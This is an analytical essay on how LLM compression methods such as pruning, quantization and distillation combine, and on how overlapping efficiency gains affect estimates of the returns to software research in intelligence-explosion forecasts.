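To test this in practice, they added the increases in perplexity from pruning alone and quantizing alone to the original model's perplexity, then compared the sum with the perplexity measured after pruning and then quantizing. They used two OPT and two Llama language models, with 125 million to 8 billion parameters, and tested each with two pruning patterns and five number formats. In 32 of the 40 combinations, the measured perplexity was within 2% of the sum. It exceeded the sum by at most 13%, for Llama-2-7B with half its weights pruned in a fixed pattern and the rest in a 6-bit format (10.68, compared with a predicted 9.42). In other cases, such as the same model and pattern with ordinary 8-bit numbers, the predicted and measured values matched to two decimal places.

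In close cases, the conclusion depends on whether the errors are measured in perplexity or loss. For Llama-3-8B with the same pruning pattern and 6-bit format, adding the increases in perplexity predicts a perplexity of 13.41, while adding the increases in loss, which means multiplying the perplexity ratios, predicts 13.87. The measured perplexity was 13.64, so the errors reinforce each other when measured in perplexity and partly cancel when measured in loss. The 13% excess for Llama-2-7B is too large for the choice of unit to explain.

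Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck*, found larger excesses when they combined quantization with low-rank decomposition, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thinner ones. They stored the weights, activations and cache at 4 bits, used decomposition to compress the models by 10%, 20% or 50%, and averaged the scores over nine tests. The average score with both methods was below the no-interaction prediction in 13 of 15 cases. For Llama-2-13B at 50%, it was 46.6, against a predicted 51.3. In the other two cases, Llama-2-7B at 20% and Llama-2-70B at 50%, it was slightly above the prediction.

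Much of the damage in this combination comes from a few very large values that decomposition produces. The rounding scale has to stretch to include them, so it represents ordinary values coarsely. Huang and colleagues rescaled the two thinner tables in opposite directions, which leaves their product unchanged and, in an example they plot, reduces the largest value from 32 to 3. For Llama-3-8B with 20% compression, this raised the average score from 54.5 to 60.3, recovering about 43% of the loss from compression. An interaction measured with one pair of implementations may therefore be smaller with a better pair.

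### Pruning before or after quantization

In experiments by Harma and colleagues, the order of the methods mattered much more than how far their combined error exceeded the sum of their separate errors. Pruning half the weights of Llama-2-7B and then storing the rest in an 8-bit format gave a perplexity of 6.32, while the opposite order gave 9.86. The two procedures also fine-tuned the model differently, so order may not explain the whole gap.

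*A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (Chhawri, Mahadik and Rooj, 2025) combined pruning, distillation and 4-bit quantization on Qwen2.5-3B in all six orders. Pruning alone made the model 1.31x smaller, and quantization alone made it 3.00x smaller. Distillation here trained the model to imitate a larger one and did not change its size. All three together made the model 3.68x smaller, less than the 3.93x that multiplying the separate reductions would give.

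Amdahl's law, applied to memory, explains the shortfall. Quantization reduces the model from 5,886 megabytes to 1,959. If it shrinks the weights it affects to a quarter of their size, about 650 megabytes must have stayed at full size, probably mostly the embeddings. Pruning overlaps with quantization because both act on the same part of the model. Pruning saves 1,393 megabytes from the original model but only 359 from the quantized one, because the weights it removes have already shrunk to about a quarter of their size.

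All six orders produced a model of the same size, but the quality varied enormously.

| Order | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4 |
| Pruning, distillation, quantization | 5.0 |
| Distillation, pruning, quantization | 5.6 |
| Pruning, quantization, distillation | 5.6 |
| Quantization, distillation, pruning | 24.1 |
| Quantization, pruning, distillation | 34.5 |
| Distillation, quantization, pruning | 53.4 |

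In all three failures, pruning came after quantization. Chhawri and colleagues blame early quantization more broadly, saying it loses information that later training can't restore. But pruning first, then quantizing, then distilling did almost as well as the best order.

In one of the successful orders, distillation followed by pruning and then quantization, the errors were independent. Multiplying the original perplexity of 3.418 by the separate ratios for distillation (0.944), pruning (1.488) and quantization (1.157) gives 5.55, the same as the measured result. The best order, with distillation after pruning, had a lower perplexity than this method predicts, presumably because distillation repaired some of the damage. These are single runs on one model, and other measures of quality rank the versions differently. When another AI model graded the answers, the best combination scored 0.733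 and quantization alone scored 0.540, although quantization alone has the lower perplexity.

Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, ran a full factorial experiment on four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. They tested each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with 0%, 30% or 50% of the weights pruned, and with or without a short round of repair training. They ran these 72 configurations, plus 48 runs that applied the techniques in other orders. Quantizing to 4 bits and then pruning made the model collapse in all 16 configurations that used that order, with a perplexity above 1,000. When they pruned first, the perplexity was about 21. Among the configurations that worked, order had no statistically significant effect.

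Nema and colleagues suggest that 4-bit weights contain too little information to survive pruning. A software problem could also explain the collapse. The 4-bit format packs two weights into each byte, so code that sets small stored values to zero would corrupt weights instead of removing them. Chhawri and colleagues converted the weights back to a longer format before pruning and got perplexities of 24 to 53, which are poor but far below 1,000.

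Another result suggests that pruning acted differently on different formats. With half the weights pruned and no repair, perplexity was 56 to 1,108 at 16 bits but 22 to 31 at 8 bits. Rounding a model's weights should not protect it from pruning, so the strong results at 8 bits are weak evidence that pruning and rounding combine well.

The repair training strongly reinforces pruning. It had no measurable effect on uncompressed models, but after 50% pruning it lowered the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 921 to 24 in about two minutes.

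### Mixture-of-experts models, memory and speed

For mixture-of-experts models, pruning can remove whole experts. Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested ten such models with 30 to 235 billion parameters. They conclude that the effect of combining methods can't be predicted from their separate results, but their perplexity figures only partly support this. They measured each model with about 20% of its experts pruned, with 4-bit weights, and with both. Multiplying the two separate perplexity ratios predicts the combined result to within 3% for nine of the ten models, and to within 1% for eight.

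The exception is MiniMax-M2. Its perplexity was 13.16 after pruning and 10.41 after both pruning and quantization, whereas the product predicts 13.74. Quantization is unlikely to repair a pruned model, so a measurement problem seems more likely than a real benefit. The other nine models are good evidence that errors can combine predictably at moderate settings, but they don't rule out interactions under heavier compression, such as 1-bit weights.

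Cache compression had nearly the same effect on quality with or without the other methods. An 8-bit cache left perplexity almost unchanged in every combination. A 4-bit cache raised it by 1.8% for the original model and by 2.3% for one with pruned experts and 4-bit weights.

The effect on speed was much less favourable. With long texts of about 32,000 tokens on an H100 chip, pruning and quantization reduced peak memory for Qwen3-30B from 60.3 to 17.1 gigabytes and made generation 1.30x as fast. Compressing the cache saved another 1.4 gigabytes but reduced generation speed to 0.63x of that level. With all three methods, the model was therefore only 0.82x as fast as the uncompressed original. The chip has to unpack the compressed cache each time it reads it, and with long texts this takes more time than the smaller cache saves. With 2,000 tokens, adding cache compression slowed the quantized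 model by only 3%.

Pruning can fail to save memory or time if the software doesn't skip the pruned weights. Nema and colleagues set scattered weights to zero, but on ordinary processors the software still stored the zeros and multiplied by them. With or without quantization, the pruned models used as much memory and ran at the same speed as the unpruned ones. A forecaster who counted 50% pruning as a 2x saving in this case would overestimate the total gain by a factor of two.

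Benazir and colleagues measured speed with one request at a time, which leaves out a major benefit of saving memory. If a chip has M gigabytes of memory, the weights take W and each request's cache takes c, the largest possible batch is

(M − W) / c

Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the model's weights take up 60, and each request's cache takes up 1, so the chip can hold 20 requests. Compressing the weights to 15 gigabytes makes room for 65 requests, a 3.25x gain. Halving the cache instead makes room for 40, a 2x gain. Doing both makes room for 130, a 6.5x gain, which is the product of the two. The gains multiply because the first method changes only the size of the weights and the second changes only the size of each request's cache. Tokens generated per second may not rise as much, since a large batch may already use all the chip's computing capacity.

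### Quantizing models after long training

How much a model loses from quantization may also depend on how long its developers trained it. *Scaling Laws for Precision* found that the damage from quantizing a finished model grows with the amount of training data, and is larger for smaller models and for fewer bits. In simplified form, the loss after quantization is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + k · D^γ

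Here k is larger for smaller models and fewer bits. More training tokens D reduce the third term and increase the fourth. The two effects balance at

D* = (βB / (γk))^(1/(β+γ))

Training beyond D* makes the quantized model worse, even though the original keeps improving. Using fewer bits raises k, which lowers D*. The largest models in that study had only 1.7 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added random noise, which resembles rounding error, to heavily trained models.

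Some compression results for larger models fit this account. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on about 290 tokens per parameter and Llama-3-8B on about 1,900. In experiments by Harma and colleagues, the 6-bit format raised perplexity by 2% for Llama-2-7B and 6% for Llama-3-8B. Pruning half the weights raised it by 23% and 82%, respectively. However, the two models also differ in training text and vocabulary.

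Comparing models within the Llama 3 family removes most of these differences but gives a less clear answer. The 70-billion-parameter model had about 210 training tokens per parameter, a ninth as many as the 8-billion-parameter model. When Zhang and colleagues stored the weights at 4 bits, the smaller model lost 8.5 points on a programming test and 3.8 on school mathematics, while the larger one lost 3.7 and 1.7. But perplexity rose more for the larger model, by 10% compared with 5% for the smaller one. The models also differ in size, which could by itself explain the smaller model's greater losses on the tests.

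A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer or by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. If longer training makes quantization more harmful, these two savings overlap. The small, heavily trained models that Roberts and colleagues found best for repeated attempts would then be among the hardest to quantize.

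## What overlap does to estimates of the software feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems expand the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and that workforce then builds still better systems. If the loop keeps speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion. Whether that happens depends on r, the returns to software research, and some estimates of r assume that separate efficiency gains multiply.

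### When the loop speeds up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers, because the easiest improvements come first. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and if it takes only 1.5 times as many.

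| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers, tripling | Months | Papers, growing by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the first case, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, and progress fizzles out. In the second, each takes 25% less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to 8 months, at which point progress in the toy model becomes infinite. Real software has limits, so a real loop would slow down before that.

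To express this in terms of r, let S be software efficiency and E cumulative research effort, both starting at 1, so that S = E^r. For S to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the effort needed for each successive doubling grows by the same factor. Meanwhile, the workforce has doubled. Therefore

time for the next doubling / time for the last = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The ratio is below 1, and progress accelerates, only if r is above 1. In the toy model, r is 0.63 when the number of papers triples and 1.71 when it grows by 50%.

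Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, uses a fuller version, in which the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way, α is the weight of research labour relative to compute for experiments, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Growth accelerates if λα is larger than β, so r = λα/β and the threshold is still 1. Their median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give an r of 1.2. Each doubling of software then takes about 3% less time than the last, compared with 11% in the simple formula.

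In both models, software "doubles" when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. This definition lets forecasters measure improvements in the AI's capability, speed and cost on a single scale, but it also requires them to decide how those improvements combine.

### Three ways to combine channels

Suppose that pretraining research alone has an r of 0.7 and post-training research alone an r of 0.5, and that the effort going into both doubles at the same time. Neither channel could sustain an acceleration by itself. If their gains multiply, however,

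S = S₁ · S₂ = E^0.7 · E^0.5 = E^1.2

so r is the sum of the two values, and progress accelerates.

Two other rules give a very different answer. In the first, the work has two parts that each initially use half of the compute, and each channel reduces the compute needed for only one part. The total compute needed, as a fraction of the original, is then 0.5/S₁ + 0.5/S₂, as in Amdahl's law, and S is 1 divided by that fraction. The part that improves more slowly takes up a growing share of the remaining compute, so r falls towards the smaller value, 0.5.

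In the second case, the channels are full substitutes. Each is a separate way of doing the same work, and their outputs add up, so S = 0.5·S₁ + 0.5·S₂. The channel that improves faster eventually accounts for nearly all of S, and r rises towards the larger value, 0.7.

| How the channels combine | Long-run r | Software gain from 1,024 times the effort | Time for each doubling, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
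| Gains multiply | 1.2 | 4,096x | 11% shorter than the last |
| Each is a bottleneck | 0.5 | 51x | Twice as long as the last |
| Full substitutes | 0.7 | 80x | 35% longer than the last |

With bottlenecks or substitutes, r is a weighted average of the channels' values, so it can't exceed the larger one. In both cases r starts at 0.6, and at 1,024 times the effort it is 0.54 with bottlenecks and 0.66 with substitutes. Moving researchers to the slower channel relieves a bottleneck only temporarily, because that channel eventually absorbs nearly all the effort.

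Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. If I is the interaction ratio, the combined gain divided by the product of the separate gains, then S = I · S₁ · S₂ and

r = r₁ + r₂ + (number of times I doubles when effort doubles)

The last term is negative when I falls, so overlap lowers r only if it gets worse as the gains accumulate. A constant overlap has no effect on r, just as it has none on yearly growth rates. To lower r from 1.2 to 1, the value of I would have to fall by about 13% with every doubling of effort.

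The 2023 post-training forecast by Lifland, Becker and Campos discounts for this kind of overlap by raising the second-largest gain to the power of 0.6. Applying this seemingly moderate discount to these two channels gives 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1, which removes the acceleration entirely.

### An estimate of r, step by step

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's estimates for several fields, which measure effort by the number of researchers. The central values are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Even the vision estimate, which has the best data, has a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

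Davidson and Houlden adjust the vision estimate for a case where AI has fully automated AI research and the stock of chips is fixed.

| Step | Adjustment | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
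| Diminishing returns by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row reflects their view that doubling training efficiency is worth more than doubling the number of copies, because it also produces a more capable model. They count it as 2 doublings of the number of copies, between the roughly 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity.

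The third row adds fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, which the vision data leave out. Davidson and Houlden think these could matter a great deal, partly by letting AI think faster, but warn that returns may diminish strongly while the base model stays the same. The 1.45 is a judgement that weighs both possibilities.

The next two rows allow for fixed hardware. As hardware grew in the past, researchers could run more experiments every year and find algorithms that work only at scales nobody had tried. To correct for the second advantage, Davidson and Houlden use an OpenAI study that measured image-recognition efficiency at a fixed level of capability. The study found a doubling time of 16 months, compared with 9 months in Epoch AI's data, which gives the factor of 9/16.

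The last adjustment assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, about ten orders of magnitude away. Software will have covered roughly three of those ten by 2030, so r loses 30% of its value. Davidson and Houlden write this proportional cut as subtracting 0.5.

The post-training factor alone decides which side of the threshold the median falls on. Without it, and with every other step unchanged,

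r = 1.4 × 2 × 0.75 × 9/16 × 0.7 ≈ 0.83

Davidson and Houlden's steps imply that r reaches 1 only if the post-training factor is at least about 1.2, though they don't give this figure themselves. This means a little under half of the improvement they attribute to post-training has to remain after accounting for any overlap with better pretraining.

Their uncertainty is much wider than this difference. They spread r evenly on a logarithmic scale from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1. The same spread around 0.83 gives about a 41% chance. Removing post-training therefore changes acceleration from likely to somewhat unlikely, but both outcomes remain possible.

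The factor of 1.45 could also be too low. If post-training improved as fast as pretraining each year, as the informal 3x-a-year figure implies, and the gains multiplied, the factor would be 2 and r would be about 1.65. But r also depends on effort, so the estimate should rise by less if the extra gains came from extra researchers whom the vision data don't count. A factor near 1 would make sense if new base models mostly learn in pretraining what earlier models learned in post-training. The experiments on post-training suggest both overlap and reinforcement, so they don't provide a better number than 1.45, but they also give no reason to treat 1.45 as a fixed bonus.

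### One training gain, spent twice

A developer whose training becomes more efficient can train a better model with the same compute, or train an equally good model that is smaller and cheaper to run. Eth and Davidson give GPT-4 as an example of the first and GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly an example of the second. A forecaster who counts the full benefit of both choices counts the same improvement twice.

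Davidson and Houlden allow a training gain both to improve the model and to reduce the compute needed to run it, and part of this is legitimate. Suppose training efficiency doubles and the developer trains a better model with the same compute. To make an equally good model by the old method, the developer would have needed twice the compute and a model about √2 times as large. The new model is therefore better than its predecessor and takes 1/√2 as much compute to run as the old method's equivalent. In their accounting, the better quality is worth about 1.5 doublings of the number of copies and the saving in compute is worth half a doubling, which add up to the 2 in the table.

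An appendix that considers running efficiency alone treats a 4x gain in training efficiency as a 2x to 4x reduction in running cost. Under the scaling law from the start of this account, that range leaves out gains that come mostly from data. If a 4x gain comes entirely from making each parameter more useful, an equally good model needs a quarter of the parameters and costs a quarter as much to run. If parameters and data each become twice as useful, running cost halves. If the whole gain comes from data, the best model for the training budget is as large as its equivalent under the old method, so running it costs the same.

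Gains in data efficiency may be the most common kind. Epoch AI reports that most of the language model progress measured in the 2024 estimate came from data efficiency rather than parameter efficiency. It calls this weak evidence, partly because small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse the result. A data gain can still lower running costs if the developer trains a smaller model on more text, but the developer then gives up some of the improvement in quality.

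Forecasters risk double counting when they measure running costs separately from training efficiency. Eth and Davidson cite a training-efficiency doubling time of about 8 months for language models, and an informal estimate that the cost of running a model of given performance has halved every 3.6 months. In 8 months, training efficiency doubles once and running efficiency doubles 2.2 times. Davidson and Houlden count the training gain as 2 doublings of the number of copies, so adding the running gain gives 4.2. But half a doubling is counted in both figures, because better training makes models of a given quality smaller, which also lowers running costs. The correct total is 3.7, so the sum is about 13% too high. An overstatement of that size would turn a true r of 0.97 into 1.1.

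Eth and Davidson avoid this by averaging the two trends into a single doubling time of about 6 months, partly because the running-cost figure also includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Davidson and Houlden avoid it by not adding a separate channel for running costs, so their steps may leave out real savings from quantization, better batching and similar methods. Including those savings could raise r.

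They do worry about double counting when they estimate how much room software has left to improve. They list seven ways in which AI training could become more efficient than human learning:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More training data than a human lifetime provides | 10x to 100,000x |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3x to 10x |
| Better data | 3x to 300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x |
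| Combining the best human variations | 3x to 10x |
| Better learning algorithms | 3x to 30x |
| Better coordination | 3x to 10x |

Multiplying the gains from these seven sources in full gives a total of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10, partly because 14 seems extremely high and partly because some of the gains may overlap. For instance, an AI with much better data may gain less from having much more of it. They mean overlap among the seven sources, not between training and running a model. They based this correction, which divides the largest possible total by 10,000, entirely on judgement.

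### What an overall estimate already contains

A forecaster can reply that overlap is already in the data. If researchers measure how fast complete systems have improved and divide that growth rate by the growth rate of effort, the resulting r includes every past overlap and reinforcement. Suppose that one doubling of effort improves pretraining by 1.62x and post-training by 1.41x when each is tested alone, but makes the complete system only 2x better. Adding the separate results would give an r of 1.2 (0.7 + 0.5). Measuring the complete system gives an r of 1 and doesn't require knowing how the parts interact.

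This is a good reply for an estimate that comes from complete systems. Davidson and Houlden write that they don't separate pretraining from post-training, or gains in capability from gains in running costs, and that as far as they can tell this doesn't bias their results in a particular direction. That is true of the simulation, which tracks a single level of software. But the value of r they use in it starts from an overall measurement of training efficiency in computer vision, and they add the effects of capability and post-training as separate factors. The reply therefore covers overlap among the methods that made vision models cheaper to train, but not overlap between those methods and post-training for language models.

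It can also fail for a true overall estimate if overlap changes in the future. As the formula for r shows, past data include overlap at the rate it was growing then. If developers have so far combined methods that repair different weaknesses, and later methods increasingly repair the same weakness, r will fall below its historical value. The balance between channels can change too. With two bottlenecks, a researcher who measured r early would find 0.6 and could not tell from that figure that r was falling toward 0.5.

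The feedback loop depends on how many research tasks an AI can finish, but researchers measure overall progress in other units, such as loss. Gains that multiply in one unit can overlap in another, so an estimate based on loss may miss overlap in the number of tasks finished.

### Progress with fixed compute

The growth of computing power is the condition most likely to change. Past software gains came while training runs were growing enormously, and in the experiments on scale dependence, some of the largest gains increased with compute. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth in compute.

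Epoch AI argues that existing estimates of r are therefore too high, because they credit research effort with gains that came from using the same few innovations in larger training runs. The post calls this a compute bottleneck. It also describes an error that makes estimates too low. Many assume that software improves 3x a year, while the post's author now thinks 10x is closer. For the same growth in research effort, the faster rate would multiply r by log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1. The author isn't sure that progress was this fast before the recent rise of post-training, and on balance considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before.

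Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, written separately from the two 2025 reports, estimate the size of the first correction. They use an earlier version of the results by Gundlach and colleagues to compare efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025. Along the actual path of growing compute, the gain is about 21,400x, a doubling time of about 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it is about 155x, a doubling time of about 13 months. If research effort grew equally in both cases, r at fixed compute would be about half as large.

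The estimate of r = 1.2 already includes Davidson and Houlden's factor of 9/16, which corrects for fixed hardware scale, so halving it would count the same problem twice and give about 0.6. Their reason for the factor is that researchers found new algorithms at each new scale. Epoch AI's reason is slightly different, but both corrections remove the contribution of growing compute from measured progress. Replacing 9/16 with Forethought's ratio of about 0.51 lowers r only to about 1.08.

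The 13-month figure also depends heavily on the change from LSTMs to transformers, which accounts for nearly all of the 155x. Without it, progress at fixed compute would have been far slower. One such change in eight years is a poor basis for predicting how often a much larger research workforce would find another.

Forethought also describes a second reading, under which an explosion could be more likely. Each new level of compute may open up a new pool of algorithms that don't work, or show no clear advantage, at smaller scales. The past rate of progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then be a poor guide to what researchers could find at 10²⁷ or 10³². If compute stopped growing at a very high level, AI researchers might have a large, barely explored pool to work through. They might also find improvements more easily, since a method with a 100x advantage stands out even when poorly implemented, while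 one with a 3x advantage can lose to a well-tuned baseline.

Both readings could be true: growing compute may have inflated past estimates of r, and today's scale may also offer better opportunities than past scales did. They have opposite effects on a forecast, because the first lowers the estimate of past progress at fixed compute, while the second gives less reason to expect future progress to resemble past progress. Small-scale experiments give the first some support, but the second rests mostly on analogy. Forethought points out that human brains are largely scaled-up primate brains but can do things that no other primate's can.

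Even with a fixed number of chips, software improvements can increase the effective scale of training. The slopes that Gundlach and colleagues fitted imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as compute to the power of about 0.39. If another improvement, such as better data, makes each unit of compute ten times as useful for both designs, the transformer's advantage at the same physical compute becomes about 2.4 times as large, just as if the developer had bought ten times as many chips. In this case, software gains would reinforce one another and could replace some of the missing growth in hardware. This works only for improvements that help both designs equally, and nobody has tested whether it holds for large models.

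An Epoch AI post names two other ways around the bottleneck. Researchers might find many new methods that work well without more training compute, though the post suggests this is hard, since people would otherwise have found them already. Or progress might come from better data and better reinforcement-learning environments, which may depend less on scale. But the evidence suggests that gains from data filtering and reinforcement learning can depend on scale too, in opposite directions. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably becomes more effective with scale, but knows of no study that measures how its compute-equivalent gain changes with scale.

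### How newer models combine kinds of progress

Most takeoff models still multiply software efficiency by computing power. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, describes two earlier models that convert research inputs into a single level of software efficiency and multiply it by training compute to get effective compute. The project's own model also uses effective compute but divides research ability into two skills. Coding determines how quickly AI can carry out experiments, and "research taste" determines how well it chooses and interprets them.

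Improvements in coding and taste don't simply multiply. As coding improves, the limited supply of compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck, and further improvements in coding matter less and less. The project therefore tests whether better taste alone could make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. With median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster. This test is close to the bottleneck rule, in which one channel has to sustain the acceleration when the other stops helping.

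The project also argues that Davidson and Houlden's unit, the number of parallel workers, is much less natural than the quality of research taste. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a related objection: models that convert all progress into a number of workers imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher known for his work on the early GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research per unit of compute on those tasks, and gives each its own ratio of progress to effort. If capability is missing, running more copies may not help at all, so adding the two ratios as if the gains always multiplied could badly overstate r.

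The AI Futures Project's model assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. This avoids counting data as a second multiplier, but data can then never become a separate bottleneck in the model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thinks modelling data separately would probably delay the milestones a little.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the project's August revision, makes the multiplication explicit. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that merges many benchmarks, and models the score as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. Every tenfold increase in training compute therefore adds the same number of points, however good the software is. Software research also adds points, and adding the two gains on the index is equivalent to multiplying them in effective compute. The model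 has no term for a software gain that grows or shrinks with scale. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge the weakness of effective compute as a unit, writing that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

The same revision adds a delay that earlier versions left out. A new training method helps only after the developer has used it to train a model, so the revision simulates the leading developer's training runs. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The delay is another bottleneck, because finding improvements faster helps less when each one has to wait for the next training run.

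By November 2026 the project had new evidence about the loop as a whole. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, to infer that AI is speeding up progress by 1.7x. Treating the causes of the acceleration as multiplying gives about the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), and treating them as adding gives 1.8x, so the choice makes little difference here.

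Measuring the speed-up of overall progress has a clear advantage over combining separate gains, because the measurement already includes any overlap between better models, better scaffolds and lower running costs. Less than three months before the 1.7x figure, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. For the new forecast, the team kept the existing model and selected the simulated histories that match the observed acceleration. This changes which parameter values look plausible, but every selected history still combines software and compute in the same way.

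The 1.7x alone also doesn't show whether r is above 1. It shows that AI already contributes a great deal to AI research while companies are still adding chips. For r to be above 1, once that contribution has raised software efficiency, the next doubling must take less time than the last with the same chips. A single measurement of speed can't show this, and a series of measurements could only if it separated the effect of better software from the effect of more compute.
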